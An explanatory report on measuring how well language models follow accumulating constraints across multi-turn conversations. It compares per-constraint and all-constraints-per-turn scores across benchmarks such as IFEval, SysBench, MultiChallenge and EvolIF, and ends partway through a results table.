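# How multi-turn instruction-following decays in language models: meeting single constraints versus meeting all of them in a turn

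## What does it mean to follow instructions across a conversation?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to write replies that meet its users' requirements. Those requirements often concern the form of a reply as much as its content. For example, a user might ask for a summary under a hundred words, an email in a formal tone, or a list in a format that another program can read. A constraint is any such requirement that someone can check a reply against. In a conversation, constraints usually still apply after the message that introduced them. A user who asks for short answers at the start expects the tenth answer to be short too, without having to repeat the request.

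Researchers measure how well a model follows instructions across a conversation in two main ways. The first is the share of individual constraints that the replies met. The second is the share of turns in which the reply met every constraint in force, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The second figure is much lower, and it usually falls faster as a conversation goes on. In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in long conversations. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5, met 88.57% of the constraints but met all of them at once in only 72.91% of turns.

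### What the model works from

A chat model normally carries only the text of the conversation from one reply to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, a developer's software sends the full conversation history with every request. (A beta option lets Anthropic's servers hold the history for a few minutes instead of having the developer resend it.) For each reply, the model reads the transcript again, including its own earlier replies, and continues it. An instruction from turn 1 is therefore still in the model's input at turn 10, along with everything added since.

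Very long chats are an exception. When a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, the product shortens the history, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. A model cannot follow a constraint that is no longer in its input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, warns that users may not know which parts of the conversation the model can still see.

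Users also change their minds. In an example from *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), a user asks for a bulleted summary, then caps it at a hundred words, and later decides against the bullets. When the user returns to the summary after discussing something else, the model should still apply the cap but not use bullets. *StateWise* treats such a conversation as a series of edits to a list of constraints, which the user can add, amend or withdraw. The constraints on the list at a given turn are the active constraints, and their number is the constraint load, *k*. In a similar example from *TurnFlow* (2026), several guests at an anniversary dinner have restrictions, two of which later lapse, so a model that still applies all of them at the end is using an outdated list.

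A reply's turn depth is its turn number in the conversation. Accumulation is the growth of the constraint load as users add requirements without withdrawing old ones. Depth and load tend to rise together in everyday chats, so a bad reply at turn 12 is not enough to tell which of them caused it.

At least one developer, OpenAI, has adopted the standard of meeting every active constraint. Under its *Model Spec*, the assistant "must strive to follow all applicable instructions", and an instruction stops applying when a later message with the same authority contradicts or overrides it. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the assistant should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies. The clause about all applicable instructions is among the 225 focus areas covered by OpenAI's 596 test prompts for the document.

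### Checking one constraint

Every score in this field is built from yes-or-no judgments of whether a reply met a constraint. Researchers get these judgments from two kinds of checker.

A program check is a short program that tests whether a reply meets a constraint. One of Varshney and Yadav's checks, max_words(80), passes a reply if it has no more than 80 words. Another looks for the forbidden word "very". Such checks take little compute and always give the same result for the same reply, but they can be too literal. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes an email that must end with the words "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts part of that sentence in bold, the formatting marks break up the string, and a naive check fails the email even though a reader would see that it ends correctly.

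Researchers use an LLM judge to check constraints that a word count can't, such as whether a reply is formal or whether it manages to "keep the persona of a tour guide", an example from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*. The judge is a second language model that reads the reply and decides whether it meets the constraint. Judges make mistakes and give conflicting verdicts, and some requirements are too vague for any judge. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an example of a constraint with an unclear standard. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, collected constraints from real chats and filtered out vague ones. They had three judge models assess each candidate and removed constraints on which the verdicts differed too often, such as "Write a creative response". The constraints they kept include "Don't use any pronouns" and a requirement that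 all responses be snarky. The judge then checks each active constraint separately at every turn.

### The two measures

Take a conversation of *T* turns. At turn *t* there are $k_t$ active constraints, and the reply meets $m_t$ of them. The constraint satisfaction rate is the share of single constraints met. One way to compute it is to take the share at each turn and average over the turns:

$$\text{constraint satisfaction rate (by turn)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{m_t}{k_t}$$

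The other is to pool all the verdicts and ignore the turns they came from:

$$\text{constraint satisfaction rate (pooled)} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t}$$

The full-turn success rate is the share of turns in which the reply meets every active constraint:

$$\text{full-turn success rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[m_t = k_t]$$

The last term equals 1 when the reply meets all $k_t$ constraints and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues write the same condition as a product of verdicts, each 0 or 1, so a single 0 makes the whole product 0.

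Suppose a user is drafting a message to a landlord with a model over four turns. In the first turn, the user sets a limit of 100 words and rules out bullet lists. In the second, the user asks for the message to end with a question, and in the third, for a formal tone. In the fourth, the user cuts the limit to 60 words. The new limit replaces the old one, so there are still four constraints to meet. A program can check the length, the bullets and the closing question, but the tone needs an LLM judge.

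| Turn | What the user changes | Word limit | No bullet lists | Ends with a question | Formal tone | Met / active | Every constraint met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets "at most 100 words" and "no bullet lists" | met | met | – | – | 2 of 2 | yes |
| 2 | Adds "end with a question" | met | met | missed | – | 2 of 3 | no |
| 3 | Adds "formal tone" | missed (118 words) | met | met | met | 3 of 4 | no |
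| 4 | Replaces 100 words with 60 | met | met | met | met | 4 of 4 | yes |

The constraint satisfaction rate averaged by turn is 85.4%, the mean of 100%, 66.7%, 75% and 100%. Pooled across all verdicts, it is 11 of 13, or 84.6%. Full-turn success is 2 of 4 turns, or 50%. A stricter scorer could require success in every turn, and this conversation would fail that test of whole-conversation success.

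Only two of the thirteen verdicts were misses, but they fell in different turns, so two turns failed. If both misses had been in turn 3, the pooled rate would still be 84.6%, but full-turn success would rise to 75%. Full-turn success therefore depends on how the misses are spread across turns as well as on how many there are.

The choice between the two averages usually matters less. Averaging by turn gives each turn the same weight, while pooling gives each constraint the same weight, so turns with more constraints count for more. When constraints accumulate over a conversation, those are the later turns. The by-turn average can never fall below full-turn success, because a fully correct turn contributes 100% to both and any other turn contributes nothing to full-turn success. The pooled rate can fall below full-turn success. If a model meets the one constraint in turn 1 and none of the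 nine in turn 2, full-turn success is 50% and the pooled rate is 10%.

The constraint satisfaction rate also depends on which constraints a tester counts. Canaverde and colleagues dropped requirements like "Answer in proper English", which models tend to meet without being asked. Counting a constraint that every reply meets raises the rate for any model that misses another constraint, but doesn't change full-turn success. A high constraint satisfaction rate may therefore partly reflect easy constraints.

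### Where the distinction comes from

Zhou and colleagues reported both figures for single replies in 2023, using a benchmark called IFEval. It has 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as a number of paragraphs, a required keyword or a ban on commas. They added one to three constraints to each base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited the results by hand, which left 541 prompts. Instruction-level accuracy was the percentage of individual constraints that a model followed, and prompt-level accuracy was the percentage of prompts in which it followed all of them.

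GPT-4, as it stood in November 2023, scored 83.57% on instruction-level accuracy and 76.89% on prompt-level accuracy. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.76% and 43.07%. The gaps were about 7 and 13 points, even with so few constraints per prompt. These are the strict scores. Zhou and colleagues also reported loose scores, for which they ran each check on eight versions of the reply, for instance with the bold marks removed or the opening line cut off, and accepted a pass on any of them. The bold postscript about the cake passes under loose scoring, but so do some replies that really do break a rule. GPT-4's prompt-level score rose to 79.30% under loose scoring.

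*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) builds on FollowBench as well as IFEval. It takes its pair of measures from FollowBench, a 2024 benchmark by Jiang and colleagues that adds constraints to a request one level at a time.

Papers name these metrics inconsistently, and the term "instruction" can mislead. In IFEval, an "instruction" is a single constraint, so instruction-level accuracy is the lenient measure. Jia and colleagues use the word for all the constraints that apply at a turn, so their "instruction satisfaction rate", which is 72.91% for GPT-5, is the strict one. Xu and colleagues use the terms constraint-level and task-level pass rates, while Canaverde and colleagues call full-turn success "per-turn accuracy". Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking the formula behind each one.

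Leading models now score close to the maximum on IFEval. In *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of nine language models, the strongest followed all instructions in 80 to 82% of prompts. In a comparison Alibaba Cloud published for the release of its Qwen3.5 model in early 2026, six leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 90.9 and 94.8. Some of the remaining points may be unattainable, since *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that a number of the 541 prompts were flawed or ambiguous and needed correction. But these high scores reflect only IFEval's 25 constraint types and short prompts. The same six models scored 58.0 to 76.5 on IFBench, a later benchmark in the same style with 58 new constraint types.

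### Who needs which figure

A developer who wants to find a weakness needs the constraint satisfaction rate, preferably broken down by type of constraint. The columns of the table above show where the landlord conversation went wrong, which the 50% figure can't show. *Eureka* breaks down IFEval results in this way and shows that stronger models were already close to 100% on constraints about the language of the reply, so a developer could look for the remaining problems elsewhere.

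Full-turn success is closer to what matters to someone who has to use the reply. If the landlord's web form accepts only 100 words, a 118-word message can't be submitted, however formal it is. This is clearest when the reply goes to another program, which may reject it over one formatting error. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* treats the all-constraints rate as the one relevant to deployment because, in practice, all constraints must hold at the same time. In that study, models that met single constraints 45% of the time might meet a complete set only 12% of the time.

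Many conversations don't require a reply to meet every instruction, though. A person who asked for 100 words and got 103 will probably use the reply, but full-turn success counts it the same as one that ignored every request. For this reason, the same study's checks also return a score between 0 and 1 for partial compliance. Both measures also miss some things that annoy users. If someone withdraws a request for bullet points and the model keeps using them, it may not break any active constraint. Varshney and Yadav call this relapse and count it separately. Under the *Model Spec*, a model that cannot fulfil an instruction should normally say so and then try to follow the others. An admitted miss is much more useful to the reader than a silent one, but both measures score them the same.

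## How do benchmarks turn single verdicts into a score for a conversation?

The thirteen verdicts from the landlord conversation gave three scores, 85.4%, 84.6% and 50%, all of which counted every turn. Benchmark designers also decide whether to check every reply or only the last one, whether the tested model sees its own earlier replies, and whether to give equal weight to each constraint, each turn or each conversation. Depending on these choices, the landlord conversation could score anything from 0 to 100%.

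### Which replies count, and whose history the model reads

Checking every turn shows where a conversation went wrong, but it requires a separate set of verdicts for each reply. Some tests check only the final reply. In Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*, for example, a model reads a prepared conversation and answers the last message. The landlord conversation would get full marks on such a test because its fourth reply met all four constraints, even though the user had already received two faulty drafts. If the conversation had ended after turn 3, it would have scored zero.

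Designers also have to supply the earlier replies in each conversation. For *StructFlowBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write both sides of 155 short conversations. At each turn, the tested model sees GPT-4o's earlier replies instead of its own. This fixed history gave all 13 models in the study the same inputs, so no model did worse at turn 4 because of a mistake it had made at turn 2.

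Other designers, including Canaverde and colleagues and Jia and colleagues, let the model continue from its own earlier replies. A draft that left out the closing question then stays in the transcript, and the model may repeat the omission. This is closer to a real chat, but it makes models harder to compare. After a few turns, each model has a different transcript, so a difference between two models' tenth replies may result from a difference between their third.

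The type of history also affects which scores make sense. With a fixed history, the next turn doesn't include the model's failed reply. A tester can still count how many turns in a row the model got right, but the count can't show whether one mistake leads to another.

### Scores for a run of turns

Full-turn success ignores the order of the turns. Several other scores take order into account, and they give quite different results for the landlord conversation, in which turns 1 and 4 were fully correct and turns 2 and 3 were not.

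| Score | What it counts | Landlord conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn only | Whether the final reply is fully correct | 1 of 1 |
| Full-turn success | Turns that are fully correct | 2 of 4 |
| Whole-conversation success | Whether every turn is fully correct | 0 |
| Opening run | Fully correct turns before the first failure | 1 of 4 |
| Longest run | Most fully correct turns in a row | 1 |
| Recovery | Failed turns that a fully correct turn follows | 1 of 2 |

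Whole-conversation success is the strictest of these scores, and it falls as conversations get longer even if the model does no worse on later turns. A model that gets each turn right 90% of the time, with failures occurring at random, will complete a ten-turn conversation without a failure only 35% of the time. A low score on a long test is therefore not evidence of decay by itself.

The opening run depends heavily on when the first failure comes. The longest run depends less on it, since a model can start badly and still build a long streak later. In the landlord conversation, both runs are one turn long because the two correct turns are not next to each other.

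Recovery measures how often a turn that meets every constraint follows one that doesn't, so a model can fix a mistake without the fix counting as a recovery. The reply in turn 2 lacked the closing question. In turn 3 the model put the question back but broke the word limit, so turn 3 doesn't count as a recovery. Turn 4 does, although the user had replaced the word limit by then.

### From single prompts to conversations

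Most of these scores were first used to grade a single reply. *FollowBench* has five levels, with one to five added constraints, and scores each level separately. The hard satisfaction rate is the share of replies that meet every constraint, and the soft satisfaction rate is the average share of constraints met. A third score counts how many levels in a row a model passes, starting from the first, so a model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 scores 2.

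*CFBench* (2024), another test of single requests, uses the same two measures but calls them "constraint satisfaction rate" and "instruction satisfaction rate". It adds a compromise that divides constraints into primary and secondary ones. A reply passes if it meets all the primary constraints and more than 60% of the secondary ones, a threshold the designers based on user feedback about how much non-compliance people will accept. On the full set of requests, OpenAI's o1-preview met 87.0% of constraints. It passed 63.4% of requests when it had to meet every constraint and 71.8% under the compromise. The difference of about eight points comes from replies that missed only secondary constraints.

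Li and colleagues apply *CFBench*'s two rates to each turn of a conversation. Their conversations average about four turns, with just under three constraints per turn (643 turns and 1,775 constraints in all). They also report the pooled rate, which they call the "decomposed requirements following ratio", and a weighted version of it. The weighted version gives double weight to structural constraints, which concern the structure of the conversation, such as whether a reply properly takes up something from two or more turns earlier. A reply that meets three ordinary constraints and misses one structural constraint has met 75% of its constraints but scores 60% with the weights.

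Seven of the 13 models met more than 94% of the constraints by the turn average, and DeepSeek-V3 did best on every measure. A later model in the same series, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, met only 73.15% of the constraints in Jia and colleagues' test, which uses longer conversations, different constraints and histories containing the model's own replies. The newer model is very unlikely to be that much worse at following instructions, so the two figures show why scores from different benchmarks can't go in one ranking.

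*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a score for the whole conversation. It tested 16 models on 500 system messages, which are instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's first message. Each system message comes with five user turns. For each turn, human annotators listed the constraints in the system message that are relevant to the user's request, 2.38 on average. In 549 of the 2,500 turns, the user asks for something that goes against the system message, and the model should follow the system message.

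The benchmark has three levels. The first two, for constraints and instructions, are the constraint satisfaction rate averaged by turn and full-turn success. The third, the session stability rate, uses the opening run. If conversation *i* has $r_i$ fully correct turns before its first failure, and there are *M* conversations of *n* turns each, then

$$\text{session stability rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{r_i}{n}$$

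The landlord conversation would score 25%. In a five-turn conversation with only one failure, the score is 0 if the failure comes in turn 1 and 80% if it comes in turn 5, while full-turn success is 80% both times. (*FollowBench* and *SysBench* both abbreviate one of their scores to SSR. In *FollowBench* it is the soft satisfaction rate, the most lenient score, and in *SysBench* it is the session stability rate, the strictest.)

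| Model | Constraints met | Fully correct turns | Session stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 76.4% | 54.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0% | 74.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 60.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.0% | 26.9% | 15.0% |

GPT-4o's 54.4% means that it got through an average of 2.7 of the five turns before its first failure. If every turn had an independent 76.4% chance of success, the score would be about 48%. The actual score is higher, which suggests that the failures either were concentrated in some conversations or came more often in later turns. *SysBench*'s overall scores aren't enough to tell which.

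### MultiChallenge: one verdict per conversation

Many developers know about models' multi-turn ability mainly from MultiChallenge, a benchmark that Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs, released in January 2025. Its score is neither of this report's two measures. Each test case is a conversation that ends with a user's message, and the model's answer to that message either passes or fails.

The cases come from four categories. Instruction retention, the category closest to this report's subject, tests whether a model still follows an instruction from the first turn. Inference memory tests whether the model takes account of personal details the user mentioned earlier. In version editing, the user and the model revise a text over several turns. Self-coherence tests whether the model stays consistent with its earlier replies and avoids giving in to the user for no good reason.

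For every case, a human writes a yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the final reply alone, without working out from a long conversation what the user wanted. For a user who can't eat nuts, the question is whether any of the suggested desserts contain them. According to Scale Labs, judges given a question agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% for judges that had to read the raw conversation.

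A pass therefore means only that the last reply got one particular thing right, not that it or the earlier replies met every active constraint. Scale Labs accepted only cases that at least three of six leading models from 2024 had failed, so even a model that fails half of them may rarely make such mistakes in ordinary chats.

In the first results from *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. In October 2026, according to Scale Labs, the leaders were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 81.95%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70% and Muse Spark at 75.52%. The margins of error are between four and just over five points, so the three ranges overlap, and under the leaderboard's ranking method, none of the three would count as clearly better than the others.

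Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a revision that replaced the judge and rewrote 54 cases that had ambiguous wording or more than one defensible answer. But scores have kept rising since the revision, when the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 65.67%. They have passed 66%, which Gupta and Siegel speculated might be a soft ceiling for current methods.

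But progress had been uneven across categories. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.96% on inference memory, while no model scored above 57.50% on version editing, where the average was about 38.5%. An overall score can hide differences this large, so a developer who cares about standing instructions should check the instruction retention score separately.

### EvolIF: a conversation that lasts until the user gives up

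In EvolIF, Jia and colleagues' benchmark, the length of the conversation depends on how well the model does, whereas the tests described so far all fix it in advance.

Jia and colleagues generate the user's side of a conversation from a script with three layers. The top layer is the topic, the middle layer is the topic's instruction, meaning its whole set of constraints, and the bottom layer is the individual constraints, with details such as the exact number of words. At each turn, the script stays on the current topic, starts a new one or goes back to an old one. It then adds, removes or changes constraints in that topic's set, and may alter their details.

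Keeping the layers separate lets the benchmark track which constraints apply when the user switches between tasks. A user might move from a letter to a recipe and return to the letter three turns later. The letter's constraints then replace the recipe's, with any changes the user makes on returning. A model that just follows the latest requirements will get this wrong.

The constraints belong to 12 groups. Two constraints from the same group would contradict each other, such as all capitals and all lower case, so a topic can have at most one from each group at a time, and the constraint load can never exceed 12. Programs check the constraints in nine groups. For the other three, which cover emotion, style and the reader's age, GPT-4.1 scores the reply from 1 to 10, and the constraint counts as met if the score is above 6.

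The topics are the 541 prompts from Zhou and colleagues' IFEval with the original constraints removed. Three language models turned the scripts into user messages in various personal styles. Automatic checkers checked whether each message was on topic and conveyed the right constraints, and a human handled messages that kept failing. Jia and colleagues also dropped dialogues that averaged fewer than two constraints over their first 20 turns. This left 150 dialogues and 4,519 turns, about 30 per dialogue, and the script can generate more when testing a model requires them.

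The simulated user starts with three points of patience. A turn succeeds only if it is fully correct:

$$P_t = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if turn } t \text{ succeeds,} \\ P_{t-1} - 1 & \text{if turn } t \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

The dialogue ends when patience reaches 0. In the landlord conversation, the user's patience would be 3 after the first turn, 2 after the second, 1 after the third and 3 again after the fourth. A failure in the fourth turn would have ended the conversation. The January 2026 preprint appears to swap the formula's two cases, so that success lowers patience and failure restores it. With that formula, a dialogue with a perfect model would end after three turns, which contradicts the description in the text.

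The simulated user in EvolIF can respond to a bad reply only by leaving. The script sets the topic and constraints of the next message regardless of the model's reply. A real user would often point out the mistake, giving the model a chance to correct it. EvolIF therefore measures how well a model keeps following instructions without feedback.

### Endurance, recovery and robustness

Jia and colleagues add three kinds of score to the two standard measures. There are *D* dialogues, and dialogue *d* lasts $N_d$ turns. The value $s_{d,t}$ is 1 if turn *t* of dialogue *d* is fully correct and 0 if it isn't. As before, *m* is the number of constraints met and *k* is the number active.

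Endurance has four versions, each an average over the dialogues. The simplest is the number of turns before the user leaves:

$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} N_d$$

The next two add up partial credit and fully correct turns:

$$\text{credit} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{t=1}^{N_d}\frac{m_{d,t}}{k_{d,t}} \qquad \text{successes} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{t=1}^{N_d}s_{d,t}$$

The fourth is the longest run of fully correct turns. For the landlord conversation, these scores would be 4, 3.42, 2 and 1.

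Recovery looks at each failed turn that has another turn after it, and asks how often the next turn succeeds:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{\sum_{t=2}^{N_d}(1-s_{d,t-1})\,s_{d,t}}{\sum_{t=2}^{N_d}(1-s_{d,t-1})}$$

Robustness is full-turn success within each dialogue, averaged over the dialogues. If $S_d$ is the number of fully correct turns in dialogue *d*, then

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{S_d}{N_d}$$

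Jia and colleagues tested ten models, six of which appear below.

| Model | Constraints met | Full-turn success | Robustness | Recovery | Turns per dialogue | Fully correct turns per dialogue | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.57% | 72.91% | 66.40% | 29.09% | 19.32 | 14.09 | 8.80 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 86.22% | 69.72% | 60.81% | 27.50% | 16.36 | 11.41 | 7.17 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 78.22% | 60.98% | 54.54% | 24.29% | 11.75 | 7.17 | 4.77 |
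| Grok 4 Fast | 76.58% | 57.77% | 46.03% | 16.01% | 9.52 | 5.50 | 4.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.37% | 48.15% | 39.37% | 19.05% | 8.10 | 3.90 | 2.76 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68.34% | 49.70% | 38.56% | 15.79% | 7.86 | 3.91 | 2.83 |

GPT-5 ranked first on all eight of the benchmark's scores, but the last-place model varied by score. Llama 4 Maverick met the fewest constraints and had the lowest full-turn success. Mistral Large 3 ranked last on recovery and robustness, and its users gave up soonest.

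Differences between models look much larger when measured by the number of fully correct turns than by the percentage of constraints met. GPT-5 met about 1.4 times as large a share of constraints as Llama 4 Maverick, but it produced 3.6 times as many fully correct turns per dialogue. The gap in turns is larger because each success extends the conversation, which gives the model a chance at another.

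### Why GPT-5 has both 72.91% and 66.40%

Full-turn success and robustness average the same verdicts in different ways. Jia and colleagues compute full-turn success by pooling the turns from all the dialogues, so a dialogue of 30 turns has ten times the weight of one with 3. For robustness, they compute the rate in each dialogue and then average those rates, giving every dialogue the same weight.

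Suppose a model fails all three turns of one dialogue and gets 27 of 30 turns right in another. Pooling all the turns gives a score of 82% (27 of 33), while averaging the two dialogues' scores, 0% and 90%, gives 45%.

On a benchmark where every conversation has the same number of turns, such as *SysBench*, the two calculations always give the same result. They differ in EvolIF because a dialogue lasts longer the better the model does in it. Pooling therefore gives more weight to successful dialogues, so every model's score is higher than its robustness. The difference is 6.5 points for GPT-5 and almost 12 for Grok 4 Fast.

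Both figures are correct. The pooled rate is the chance that a reply picked at random from all the model's replies is fully correct. Robustness describes the average dialogue, including those that failed right away, so it may be closer to what a user starting a new conversation can expect. But it is a poor choice for comparison with other benchmarks, because the rule that ends the dialogues lowers it.

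### Three failures at the end of each dialogue

A dialogue that ends because the user has lost patience always ends with three failures, which lower the score more in a shorter dialogue. A model that got everything right until then would score only 62.5% in an eight-turn dialogue and 70% in a ten-turn one. Jia and colleagues point out this limit themselves.

Suppose that all the dialogues ended in this way. The final three failures then made up 16% of GPT-5's turns and 38% of Mistral Large 3's. Leaving them out of the pooled rate gives

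$$\text{GPT-5: } \frac{14.09}{19.32-3} \approx 86\% \qquad \text{Mistral Large 3: } \frac{3.91}{7.86-3} \approx 80\%$$

The gap between the two models shrinks from 23 points to about 6. But the models' scores are now too high, because the calculation excludes turns because they failed. For example, suppose a player tosses a fair coin, counts heads as a success, and stops after three tails in a row. The average game lasts 14 tosses, of which 7 are heads, so the pooled rate is the correct 50%. Excluding the last three tosses raises it to 7 out of 11, or 64%.

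So the stopping rule alone doesn't distort the pooled rate if a model has the same chance of success on every turn. Mistral Large 3 clearly didn't. It succeeded in 49.70% of its turns, but its dialogues lasted about 8 turns, whereas a coin flipped until it lands tails three times in a row takes 14 flips on average. The model's failures must have come in clusters. Before the three failures that ended the average dialogue, it had got about four turns in five right, compared with 64% for the coin. GPT-5 differed mainly in how long it took to fail three turns in a row.

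The clusters also show up in the recovery scores. GPT-5 failed an average of 5.23 turns per dialogue, including the three in a row at the end. The last of these had no turn after it, which leaves 4.23 failures from which GPT-5 could have recovered. Two of those were also in the final run, so another failure followed each of them. At most 2.23 of the 4.23, or 53%, can have led to a success, while GPT-5 succeeded on 73% of all its turns. Its reported recovery of 29.09% is therefore partly a result of the stopping rule, since even a model that recovered from every earlier failure would have scored far below 100%. Still, GPT-5 was clearly less likely than usual to succeed right after a failure.

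Jia and colleagues interpret the low recovery scores as a widespread lack of resilience. They may be right, but a simpler possibility is that the same constraint keeps causing failures. Constraints usually carry over from one turn to the next, so a model that can't write a reply with exactly seven mentions of a keyword will probably keep failing while that constraint is in force, whether or not it has detected its earlier failures. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a record of which constraints caused each failure in a run, which the recovery score doesn't include.

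The same caution applies to when the dialogues ended. Half of the dialogues with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro had ended by around turn 15, and half of those with the other models by around turn 10. The steepest drops came at turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, which Jia and colleagues see as signs of a shared limit on how much complexity the models can handle. The earlier drop also occurs because no dialogue can end before its third turn, so any model that can't cope with a dialogue's opening constraints will drop out at that point.

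How long a model lasts also depends on the user's patience. Jia and colleagues repeated the calculation for users who leave after one failure or after two in a row. With the least patient user, GPT-5 collected 7.03 turns' worth of partial credit per dialogue and Llama 4 Maverick 2.02. With the standard three points of patience, the figures were 17.11 and 5.21. The change in patience alone widened GPT-5's lead from 5 turns' worth of credit to almost 12.

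Even the instructions before the dialogue affect the result. EvolIF's default system message explains what the task requires. When Jia and colleagues removed it in a trial with 50 dialogues, Gemini 3.0 Pro's robustness fell from 61.49% to 52.22%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 35.65% to 37.54%.

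## Why are so few turns fully correct when most constraints are met?

Most of the gap between the two measures arises because a turn counts as fully correct only if the model meets every constraint. A turn with five active constraints gives the model five chances to fail, so a model can follow nearly every instruction and still produce many flawed replies. The number of flawed replies depends on how many constraints are active, how reliably the model meets each one, and whether its misses fall in the same replies or in different ones.

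### The power rule

Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, and missing one constraint makes it neither more nor less likely to miss another. The chance of meeting two is then *p* × *p*, and the chance of meeting all *k* is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = p^k$$

| Chance of meeting each constraint | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
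| 95% | 95.0% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 34.9% |

With ten constraints, a model that meets each of them 90% of the time gets only about one reply in three fully right. To get nine replies in ten fully right, it must meet each constraint about 99% of the time. Even a gain from 98% to 99% on single constraints raises the share of fully correct replies from 82% to 90%.

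The rule also explains how full-turn success can fall during a conversation while the constraint satisfaction rate stays flat. Say a user adds one constraint per turn for ten turns, and the model meets each constraint 95% of the time throughout. The constraint satisfaction rate is 95% at every turn, but full-turn success falls from 95% in the first turn to 60% in the tenth because the model has more constraints to meet at once.

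### How far off the rule can be

Real failures aren't independent, so it helps to know what the two measures allow without that assumption. Take a set of replies that each have *k* constraints, and let *p* now be the average share met. The average reply then contains *k*(1 − *p*) misses. If a failed reply contains *a* misses on average, then

$$\text{full-turn success} = 1 - \frac{k(1-p)}{a}$$

This is exact, whatever caused the misses. The value of *a* must lie between 1 and *k*, which gives the limits

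$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - k(1-p)\bigr) \;\le\; \text{full-turn success} \;\le\; p$$

If each constraint is met 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9) and each reply has five constraints (*k* = 5), a hundred replies contain about 50 misses. If every miss falls in a different reply, 50 replies fail and full-turn success is 50%. If each failed reply misses all five constraints, only 10 replies fail and full-turn success is 90%. The power rule, *p*^*k*, gives 59%, near the bottom of this range, because independent misses mostly occur alone, averaging about 1.2 per failed reply.

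The share of fully correct turns is higher when failures occur together than when the same number are spread across more turns. Failures that occur together often have a common cause. For example, a model that writes one sentence too many can break two constraints that depend on the number of sentences, and a refusal can break nearly every constraint in the turn.

Variation between replies also raises full-turn success above what the power rule predicts. Suppose half of a model's replies are to easy requests, where it meets every constraint, and half are to hard ones, where it meets each constraint 80% of the time. It meets 90% of constraints overall, so the power rule predicts 59% full-turn success with five constraints. The actual rate is the average of 100% and 33%, or 66%, because the easy half is 41 points above the prediction and the hard half is only 26 points below it. Averaging the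 results of a strong model and a weak one has the same effect, even if each model's failures are independent.

Unequal difficulty within a turn instead lowers the share of fully correct replies for a given average. If a model always meets four constraints and meets the fifth half the time, it meets 90% on average but gets only 50% of its replies fully right, the lowest share possible with that average. If it never meets the fifth, the two scores are 80% and 0%, and a developer who looks only at the 80% could miss that no reply is fully correct. Full-turn success cannot exceed the success rate on the hardest constraint that is present in every turn.

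### ManyIFEval

An early statement of the power rule appears in a Japanese conference paper from March 2025, *大規模言語モデルにおける複数の指示追従成功率を個々の指示追従成功率から推定する* (roughly, "Estimating language models' success rate on multiple instructions from their success rates on individual instructions"). Keno Harada and colleagues (原田, 山崎 et al., 2025) proposed estimating a model's chance of following several instructions by multiplying its success rates on the individual ones. Their version gives each constraint its own rate. If a model meets two constraints half the time and two others 90% of the time, the estimate for meeting all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 20%, compared with 50% if only the hardest constraint is considered.

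In a test on ManyIFEval, multiplying the rates at which GPT-4o met individual constraints closely predicted how often it met all of them. ManyIFEval attaches one to ten constraints to writing tasks from IFEval and checks them all with programs. The test used all 120 combinations of three constraints from ten types. Rates measured on half of the combinations, where each constraint appeared with two others, predicted that GPT-4o would get 60.9% of replies fully right on the other half. It got 61.9%. Rates from prompts with only one constraint gave a slightly worse prediction of 65.2%.

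原田 and colleagues suggest two reasons why the failures might be close to independent. They had removed constraints that contradict each other, and the remaining ones seldom affect the same words. For example, a program's licence notice goes at the top of the file, while a rule about the length of variable names applies only when the model names a variable.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, covers ten models and 2,160 prompts. Each of its 216 writing tasks appears in ten versions, with one to ten constraints. Because the tasks stay the same as constraints are added, harder tasks can't explain the lower scores. The table compares some of the ten-constraint results with the power rule's predictions.

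| Model | Constraints met | Replies fully correct | Power rule |
|---|---|---|---|
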